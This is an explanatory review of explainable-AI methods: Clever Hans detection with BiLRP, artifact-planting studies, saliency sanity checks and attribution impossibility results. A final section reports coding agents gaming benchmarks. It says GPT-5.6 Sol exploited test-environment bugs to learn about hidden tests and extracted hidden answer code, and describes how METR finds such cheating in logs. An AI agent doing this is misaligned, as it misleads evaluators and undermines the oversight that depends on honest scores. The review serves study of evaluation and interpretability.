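A similarity always involves two pictures, so its explanation should consist of pairs, with one feature from each. BiLRP, an extension of LRP, computes them as

$$\text{BiLRP}(y) = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

LRP first splits each number in each picture's representation among that picture's features. The symbol $\otimes$ then means multiplying every share from the first picture by every share from the second. For each pair of features, one from each picture, the sum of these products over all $k$ is the pair's relevance.

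Suppose that two X-rays each have two features, a text label and a lung, and that the representation has two numbers (all values are invented). In picture A, the first number is 4, with 3 from the text and 1 from the lung, and the second is 1, all from the lung. In picture B, the first number is 2, all from the text, and the second is 2, with 1 from each feature. The similarity is 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10, and BiLRP divides it like this:

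| | Text in B | Lung in B |
|---|---|---|
| Text in A | 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6 | 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Lung in A | 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 |

The four relevances add up to 10, and 6 of the 10 come from the pair of text labels. A doctor would want the 6 to be in the bottom right cell.

Each image Kauffmann and colleagues used has 50,176 pixels, so comparing two images involves about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels. They therefore grouped pixels into patches and drew lines only between pairs of patches with high relevance. For pairs of COVID-19 images, the lines connected written annotations. The model correctly represented the images as similar, but based that similarity on the text.

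This matters for the classifier because of how it works. It was a support vector machine, whose output one can write as a weighted sum of similarities to the training pictures:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y(x, x_i) + \theta$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $\theta$ come from training, and a positive output means COVID-19. If the similarities depend on annotations, the output can too. Ordinary LRP heatmaps of the classifier supported the idea that it does. Evidence for COVID-19 lay largely on annotations, and evidence against it lay on annotations in the upper right corner, where the NIH images have them. Most GitHub negatives have no annotation there, which would explain why the classifier so often classified them as positive.

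Kauffmann and colleagues did not erase or swap the annotations, so the explanation remains a well-supported guess. The GitHub negatives may also be harder to classify for medical reasons, such as other lung diseases in those patients. DeGrave and colleagues did swap markers in images from the same two sources, and their results make the guess more credible, but they tested a different network.

Splitting the accuracy by source would have exposed the fault without BiLRP. The split is easy to compute and, unlike BiLRP, measures how much the fault reduces accuracy. But it requires a record of where each picture came from. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that BiLRP needs neither this record nor labels for a particular task. BiLRP also identified a feature that someone could remove, whereas a false positive rate of 40% on the GitHub pictures does not identify the cause.

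### Trucks with logos and fish with people

The same study compared CLIP with two other models that learn without labels, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. These two learn to produce similar representations for cropped and recoloured copies of the same picture. Kauffmann and colleagues built linear classifiers on each model's representations for two groups of ImageNet classes, eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish.

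BiLRP showed that CLIP matched images of garbage trucks by a logo in the lower left corner, apparently the watermark that Anders and colleagues had found in that class. SimCLR and Barlow Twins used the truck itself. For some kinds of fish, all three models matched images by the people holding the fish. CLIP used their faces, and the other two used their bodies.

To see whether this affected accuracy, Kauffmann and colleagues added a similar logo to every truck picture. For the fish, they kept only pictures with people and gave the classes more equal weight, so that a person was no longer a clue to the species. The last row of the table gives results for an ordinary network trained with labels.

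| Representation | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck result is convincing. Only CLIP's accuracy fell by more than a percentage point, and in 55.1% of its errors on the pictures with logos, it called another vehicle a garbage truck, compared with less than 15% for the other models. The loss is modest, though, at about 18 of 400 pictures.

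The fish result is weaker, because every model also scored below its original figure on pictures without people. Splitting the pictures into two groups can't by itself put both below the overall average, so some of the loss probably comes from the new weights. SimCLR scored as low without people (78.4%) as with them, and only Barlow Twins was clearly worse with people (75.6% against 81.1%). The wrong answers on pictures with people are stronger evidence, because more than 70% of SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' were one of the six species that people most often hold in the original photographs, compared with 55.4% for the network trained with labels.

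Kauffmann and colleagues blame the learning methods more than the data. Text and faces help to match a picture with its caption, so CLIP's training strengthens the model's response to them. Cropping keeps whatever is in the middle, often a person, and tends to cut off a logo in the corner. This explanation fits the results, but CLIP also learned from different pictures, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

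The journal version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), calls such effects "widespread" in unsupervised learning. Four image representations and a handful of defect-detection models are limited evidence for such a broad claim, although finding a problem in most of them is cause for concern.

To correct CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues switched off the units in an early layer that respond most to text. Switching off five groups of these units raised accuracy on the trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0% and left it at about 85% on the original pictures. Switching off 20 groups lowered both to 81.2%. Anders and colleagues corrected finished classifiers, but this correction changes the representation, so other classifiers built on it could also benefit. However, a picture classifier sometimes needs text, for instance to read a road sign. Kauffmann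 and colleagues report no correction for the X-ray classifier.

### Better pictures, more missed defects

Factories have few pictures of defects, and the next defect may look like none of them. Their inspection models therefore often learn from flawless products only and flag whatever looks different. Kauffmann and colleagues built a simple model of this type, D2Neighbors, for MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials. It stores the flawless training pictures $u_1, \dots, u_N$ and gives a new picture $x$ the anomaly score

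$$o(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\gamma \lVert x - u_j\rVert^2}\right)$$

Here $\lVert x - u_j\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel differences between the two pictures. The formula is a soft version of the minimum. With $\gamma = 1$ and three stored pictures at distances of 10, 12 and 50, the score is about 11, and moving the third picture to 500 would not change it. The model reports a defect if the score exceeds a threshold.

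The usual measure for such a detector is F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of defects found, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of missed defects. D2Neighbors averaged 0.92 on the five categories that Kauffmann and colleagues kept because it did well on them: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. It missed 4% of the defects.

Heatmaps of the pixels mostly highlighted the defects, but some relevance lay scattered over the background. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues attributed the score to frequencies as well. The discrete cosine transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns $v_k$, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to fine grain (high frequencies). Transforming a picture and then transforming it back leaves the model's output unchanged, but LRP can stop halfway and assign relevance to the patterns. If $\Delta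 = x - u$ is the difference from a stored picture, the share of pixel $i$ at frequency $k$ in the squared distance is

$$R_{ik} = \Delta_i\,[v_k]_i\,(v_k \cdot \Delta)$$

A two-pixel picture has two patterns, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ for what the pixels have in common and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ for the contrast between them. If the differences are 3 and 1, the squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
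|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequency | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| High frequency | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The columns give the usual heatmap and the rows give the attribution by frequency. In the real pictures, the unexplained background relevance came mainly from high frequencies. It fell on details such as specks on the pills, wood grain and individual toothbrush bristles, none of which usually indicates a defect.

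Kauffmann and colleagues had originally shrunk the photographs with a crude method that keeps one pixel and discards its neighbours, which leaves a lot of noise. To test this, they shrank the new photographs with a better method, which averages neighbouring pixels first, and left the stored ones as they were. A factory could easily make the same change in a software update. The average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%.

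For every 100 defective products, these averages would mean roughly 96 defects found and 13 false alarms before the change, and 74 found and 11 false alarms after it. The drop in performance comes almost entirely from missed defects.

The model did worse on better pictures because noise had been adding to every score. Suppose it reports a defect when the squared distance between the new picture and a stored one exceeds 100. A defect adds 50 to that distance, and the noise in each picture adds 30. A defective product then scores 110, and the model reports it. Without the noise in the new picture, the same product scores 80 and passes. A flawless product's score drops from 60 to 30, so the gap between the two is still 50, and lowering the threshold would solve the problem in this invented case. Kauffmann and colleagues do not report how much a new threshold would have helped the real model.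 Their result therefore shows that the detector is badly calibrated for the new pictures, but not necessarily that it can no longer recognise defects.

They repeated the test with other models. Two are versions of D2Neighbors, one that adds up the plain differences instead of their squares and one that adds up their fourth powers. Another, PatchCore, is a more advanced detector that compares small patches using features from a pretrained network. They also tried to correct the problem by blurring all pictures, both before training and in use.

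| Model | Old resizing | New resizing | Old resizing, blurred | New resizing, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, plain differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squares | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Higher powers helped because they give large differences more weight. If a defect changes 10 pixels by 1 and noise changes 1,000 pixels by 0.1, the noise contributes ten times as much as the defect to the plain sum, the same amount to the sum of squares, and a hundredth as much to the sum of fourth powers. A factory choosing by the original F1 scores would have picked the version with plain differences, whose score fell the most.

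PatchCore's scores also fell, which shows that the problem isn't limited to simple models. They fell from 0.89 to 0.64 for toothbrushes but only from 0.98 to 0.96 for wood, so the average understates the drop for toothbrushes.

The blur removes much of what the better resizing removes, so it was bound to help against this particular change, but it might do nothing against a new lamp or camera. This overlap doesn't explain why PatchCore also improved on the old pictures, from 0.92 to 0.97, which suggests that the noise was already hurting its performance before the resizing changed. With squared differences, the F1 score for toothbrushes rose from 0.93 to 0.98, even though blurring could hide fine defects such as bent hairs.

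## Experiments with planted artifacts that test the explanations themselves

In the cases so far, an explanation usually led researchers to a fault. Such cases don't show how often explanations miss faults, because unnoticed faults go unreported. To count the misses, researchers have to know in advance what a model relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore planted the artifacts themselves to test whether explanations would warn an engineer who receives a finished model and doesn't know what might be wrong with it.

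The experiments used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each experiment added one artifact to the training pictures of a single class, such as all the hand X-rays of children just before puberty. The artifact was a hospital tag with the letters MGH, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

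To check that a model had learned the artifact, the researchers added it to pictures the model had placed in other classes and counted how many switched to the artifact's class. This repeats the experiment with the copyright tag and the car on many pictures. They kept a model as "spurious" if more than 85% of the pictures switched, and as "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for every combination of artifact and class.

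### What the heatmaps caught and missed

Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods. The gradient is the sensitivity analysis described earlier. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of a picture. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black picture to the real one. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values while working backward through the network.

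They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that has relevance only on the artifact. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical maps, and they read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. All the pictures behind this table contained the artifact:

| Method | Hands, tag, spurious model | Hands, tag, normal model | Dogs, tag, spurious model | Dogs, tag, normal model | Hands, blur, spurious model |
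|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

The heatmaps of the spurious models highlighted the tag but mostly missed the blur, for which no method scored above 0.35 on any of the three collections. Even a perfect map would have been hard to interpret for the blur, because relevance on the background suggests that the model uses the scenery, and few people would think that it uses the background's sharpness.

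The false alarms are more worrying. Heatmaps of normal models also highlighted the tag, although adding it hardly ever changed those models' predictions. For the dogs, the gradient map was closer to the ideal map when the model ignored the tag (0.76) than when the model relied on it (0.71). Someone who saw such a map would wrongly conclude that the normal model relied on the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of spurious and normal models on pictures without the artifact. If these maps look alike, an engineer who has only clean pictures can't tell from them that a model is spurious. For the tag, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation but only 0.32 to 0.42 with the other methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods would reveal the problem. By their own scale, though, 0.32 to 0.42 is weak similarity, so the maps did differ. That range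 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps differ between two normal models trained with different random seeds.

This comparison also covers only some of the ways an artifact can be unknown. Nobody suspected the copyright tag in the horse pictures, but a fifth of them contained it, so anyone who looked through the heatmaps had a chance of finding it. An engineer whose pictures all lack the artifact can't find it this way.

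### Concepts, training examples and 200 users

The study tested two other kinds of explanation. One was concept activation, in which a user collects pictures that share a feature, such as floppy ears, and the method estimates how strongly that concept raises the score of a class. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user supplied examples of them, but detected the blur poorly even with examples. When the user tested only legitimate concepts, such as the regions of the hand that radiologists look at, the scores of spurious and normal models did not differ detectably. Concept activation raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

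The other kind of explanation ranks the training pictures by their influence on one prediction. If the predicted picture had a tag, the top-ranked pictures included more tagged ones for a spurious model. But someone had to choose a tagged picture and notice what the top-ranked ones had in common.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group received a warning about possible artifacts and the other did not. The table gives the median ratings:

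| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, none of the explanations worked. This slightly understates the effect of the heatmaps. Among people without a warning, those who saw heatmaps gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 and the normal one a 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The heatmaps made people more doubtful about the spurious model, but not enough to reject it. These medians are coarse, however. Among people who had a warning but saw only predictions,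 the spurious model even got a better rating than the normal one.

### The reply from Explainer Divergence Scores

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) objects that these similarity scores have no clear zero point. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known artifacts, while a perfect heatmap scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity below 0.001 between two random pictures, so the zero point seems to depend on how the maps are prepared. This also weakens the evidence for false alarms, since part of a score like 0.56 may come from areas that are blank in both maps. The unclear zero point does not explain why the dog maps matched the tag about equally well for spurious and normal models.

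Cardozo and colleagues instead test an explainer by training a second network, the detector, to predict from a single explanation whether the explained model relies on an artifact. The explainer's score is the detector's accuracy, so 50% is no better than chance.

For each artifact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The images were simple computer-drawn shapes from two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The artifacts were a small square in a corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. In the table, "hardest" refers to images without the artifact, from classes that never had it in training.

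| Explanation and artifact | dSprites, all | dSprites, hardest | 3dshapes, all | 3dshapes, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Heatmap, noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Training examples, square | 88.7% | 86.0% | 67.5% | 61.5% |
| Training examples, noise | 79.5% | 70.7% | 70.3% | 64.5% |
| Concepts, square | 71.5% | 57.8% | 59.5% | 56.2% |
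| Concepts, noise | 74.4% | 65.2% | 56.9% | 56.6% |

On 3dshapes, the detector recognised nearly every spurious model from heatmaps that had no apparent connection to the artifact. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that a person would see nothing unusual in these heatmaps, and they don't know how the artifact affected them.

This corrects the first study on one point by showing that explanations of clean pictures can contain information about a hidden artifact. But the detector had learned from 140 models whose faults were known, all with the same artifact as the models in the test. An engineer who could build those 140 models would already know what to look for. Training the detector on squares and testing it on stripes would come closer to the situation of someone who has one suspicious model and doesn't know what the artifact is. Cardozo and colleagues also left out background blur, real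 photographs and human users, so the first study's doubts about what people can do with heatmaps remain.

### Heatmaps that survive random weights

A heatmap is useless for finding faults if it looks the same whatever the model has learned. An edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines, makes attractive pictures of this kind without any model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, to test whether the heatmaps produced by attribution methods would change.

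The gradient maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. In the Integrated Gradients maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative relevance lost its structure almost immediately. A viewer who looked only at the strength of the relevance would have missed this change.

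In a second test, networks were trained on pictures with shuffled labels. They memorised over 95% of these labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that trained and random networks can produce similar maps because of the choice of pictures. A handwritten digit is the only thing on a black background, so a random network may respond to it too, and both maps can be right. They therefore added a second shape to some pictures and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. It also passed when they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso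 and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Their evidence is mainly example maps, but these are enough to refute the claim that the method never depends on the model.

LRP, which produced most of the heatmaps in the earlier cases, also does poorly in the randomisation test. Binder, Weber and colleagues defend it in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Several of them helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in the result, but anyone can check their arguments. They argue that a method can pass the test by producing noise, because two unrelated noise maps never look alike. They also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should be blank in a faithful heatmap both before and after randomisation.

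They also randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, a network in which some connections skip layers. The network's outputs for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the originals, so the model had changed little and its heatmap shouldn't have changed much either.

Binder and colleagues then blurred the regions that each method ranked highest in 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The output fell faster with LRP and Guided Backpropagation than with the gradient or Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the order in the randomisation test. They accept that test as a check for whether a heatmap depends on the weights at all, but not as a way to rank methods. That seems right, since a map that never changes on any task is worthless, but a large change may only mean that the map is noisy. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports that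 its results depend on how one draws the random weights.

### Suppressors: relevance on a feature that carries no answer

Even a heatmap that describes the model correctly can mislead. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a very small example. A model should recover a signal $s$ from two measurements, and the noise $d$ has nothing to do with $s$:

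$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad \hat{s} = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The prediction $\hat{s}$ always equals $s$. Suppose that $s = 1$ and $d = 5$, so $x_1 = 6$ and $x_2 = 5$. LRP's basic rule gives $x_1$ a relevance of 6 and $x_2$ a relevance of −5, and the gradient gives 1 and −1. Both methods mark $x_2$ as important, although $x_2$ alone carries no information about $s$. Such a feature is called a suppressor, because the model uses it only to cancel noise in another feature.

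The usual check, setting $x_2$ to 0, doesn't remove the problem, because it edits one input without changing that input's cause in the world. The edit moves the prediction from 1 to 6, which seems to confirm that $x_2$ matters. But if the noise itself changes from 5 to 3, both measurements change and the prediction stays at $4 - 3 = 1$.

A doctor's photographs could contain a suppressor. For example, a skin classifier might use a colour card beside the mole to correct for the lighting. A heatmap would highlight the card, and covering the card would change the output. The same would happen with plasters if a classifier had learned to associate them with harmless moles. But if the card appears equally often beside harmless and dangerous moles, its presence doesn't help predict the diagnosis, and using it to correct for the lighting is good practice.

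Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, want methods to meet a formal criterion that excludes suppressors. If a method gives feature $x_j$ an importance $e_j$ other than zero, that feature must have a statistical association with the right answer $y$:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

LRP, Integrated Gradients and several other popular methods violate this criterion. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same weakness in experiments on artificial data. The Pattern method meets the criterion in simple linear cases by relating the model's output to each feature separately. In the example, the output's covariance with $x_1$ is the variance of $s$, and its covariance with $x_2$ is zero. Haufe and colleagues' revised version of April 2026 lists extensions to non-linear models, which meet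 the criterion under stated conditions.

The obvious reply is that the model does need $x_2$. If the sensor that measures it breaks, the predictions will be wrong, and an explanation that gives it zero importance would hide this risk. Haufe and colleagues accept that different users need different explanations, and their criterion is a minimum requirement. The criterion would not catch a Clever Hans predictor, because a copyright tag that accompanies horses is associated with the right answer. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that existing methods don't distinguish suppressors from features that create a spurious correlation. Distinguishing them requires looking at the data as well as the model.

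### What attribution can't determine

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, such as a black picture. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory.

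With only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution. In this invented example, the input is $x = 1$, the baseline is 0, and each model's output is linear between the given values. The segment ending at $x = 1$ continues past it with the same slope.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution | If $x$ rises slightly above 1, the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
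| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | rises |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | falls |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | stays the same |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | rises |

A, B and C all have an attribution of 1, although each responds differently to a small increase. D has an attribution of 0, although its output does respond. The attribution depends on behavior at a distant baseline, so it doesn't determine behavior near the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that this problem arises for any model class flexible enough to contain such bent functions, including ordinary neural networks. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of detecting a behaviour in any model that has it, and specificity the lowest probability of correctly ruling it out in any model that lacks it. A test based only on the attribution then satisfies

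$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Coin flips reach the same limit, with 0.5 for each. The theorem covers questions such as whether a model reacts to the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray.

This is a worst-case result, and real networks might behave better. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied single features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. On tabular data, simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did better, but on images, no method did. However, the image test varied single pixels, and people don't usually read heatmaps one pixel at a time. The theorem also doesn't directly cover LRP, whose scores add up to the output itself instead of a difference from a baseline. For linear models, most attribution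 methods give correct answers, and the gradient is reliable for tiny changes.

Their alternative is to state the question precisely and run the model many times with the feature changed. Removing and adding the copyright tag was a small version of this.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit, for strongly correlated features. Suppose two features are nearly identical, and one training run produces a model that uses the first while another produces an equally accurate model that uses the second. A faithful ranking has to change between the two models, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them unless it leaves the two features unranked. The paper includes a computer-checked proof and recommends averaging over many models as a partial solution. But an average describes what training tends to produce, while the hospital or factory will use only one model.

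These limits remain even when several attribution methods agree. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual axioms push methods towards similar attributions, so the methods may agree because they share assumptions.

### From a suspicion to a finding

A heatmap alone can justify suspecting a feature and testing it, but not calling the model a Clever Hans predictor, because the tag showed up brightly even for models that ignored it. A heatmap with nothing odd in it doesn't rule out a Clever Hans predictor either, since the artifact may be something like a blur, which is hard to spot in a heatmap.

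Editing the feature in enough pictures, and comparing the results with those of a control edit of the same size, can show that the output depends on the feature in pictures of that kind. Calling the feature a spurious cue also requires checking that it accompanies the label in the training data, which would rule out the colour card but not the copyright tag.

No heatmap method reliably revealed the background blur, even though adding it moved more than 85% of the pictures to the wrong class. But anyone who suspected the blur would have found the fault in minutes by blurring a few backgrounds.

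## Coding agents whose scores depend on how cheating is counted

A coding agent is a language model that works on a computer by itself, reading files, editing them and running commands until it submits its work. The software around it logs every command and result, so people can see what the agent did without a heatmap. But the agent's benchmark score usually depends only on automatic tests of the submitted code, not on the log.

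OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how SWE-bench works, a benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers have already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). Some tests fail on the old code and should pass if the patch resolves the issue. Others check that the rest of the code still works. The agent never sees the tests, and it gets credit only if all of them pass.

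A coding agent that gains access to the tests or a stored answer can pass without solving the problem, and its score will look the same as if it had solved it.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent may work much faster.

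METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, of which there are over a hundred in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $\beta$ controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t = h$, the exponent is 0 and the chance is 50%.

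People can dispute whether exploiting a score is cheating, as with the Pinball agent, so METR defines the term. An agent cheats if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup, although it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate.

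METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure. For Sol, it also reported what happens under two other rules:

| A run with cheating counts as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A failure (METR's standard) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards it | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| A success | over 270 hours | not reported |

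Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by the standard rule. If cheating counts as success, Sol can do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

An invented example shows why the figures differ so much. An agent succeeds in 90% of its runs on one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it solves 20% honestly, fails 40% and cheats in the other 40%. A curve through these two points gives a horizon of 5.5 hours if cheating counts as failure, 8.2 hours if the cheating runs are excluded, and 30 hours if cheating counts as success. The 30-hour figure is almost twice the length of the longest task, so no run has tested it. METR warns that its real measurements are also unreliable above 16 hours.

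Each rule assumes something about what the agent would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes it would have failed every time, which is too harsh if it could have solved some of those tasks. Counting cheating as success assumes it would have succeeded every time. Discarding the runs assumes it would have done as well as in its honest runs, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. Sol's horizon for honest work should lie somewhere between the lowest and highest figures, but if METR missed some of the cheating, even 11.3 hours could be too high.

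METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. That is plausible, but the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Counting exploits had roughly doubled GPT-5.4's time horizon, whereas it multiplied Sol's by more than 20. Smith's AI-generated news item, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, puts the GPT-5.4 figure at 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if exploits count.

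METR has since added tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some of the new tasks are far longer than the old ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but METR still has to decide how to count runs in which the agent cheats.

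### How METR finds the cheating

Runs in which the agent cheats pass the tests, so METR has to look for them in the logs. One evaluation produces about 1,000 runs. METR says that language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and that staff flag others by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs before METR changes any scores. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, including this check.

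A log is a simpler explanation than a heatmap because it doesn't require a rule for distributing relevance. If the log contains a command that opened the hidden tests, the agent ran that command. The task's developers can also use the log to find out how the agent got access and block it.

### Correct patches that fail, and answers seen in training

Unlike cheating, badly designed tests can make a score too low. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept the 500 that seemed sound, under the name SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark.

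OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For instance, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. One of these problems came from a patch that fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

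The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed. But even if the other 362 problems are all sound, the 82 flawed ones make up 16% of the set. An agent that always wrote correct code but never guessed the unstated requirements might score only about 84%.

A model that has been exposed to a problem's solution doesn't have to guess requirements missing from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1.

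To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description, and Gemini did so given only a problem's ID. All three must have been trained on at least some of the benchmark.

Problems with unstated requirements favour models that remember the original fix, so the two faults don't simply cancel out. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the audit, which shows that models had seen some problems but does not measure how many points this added to their scores.

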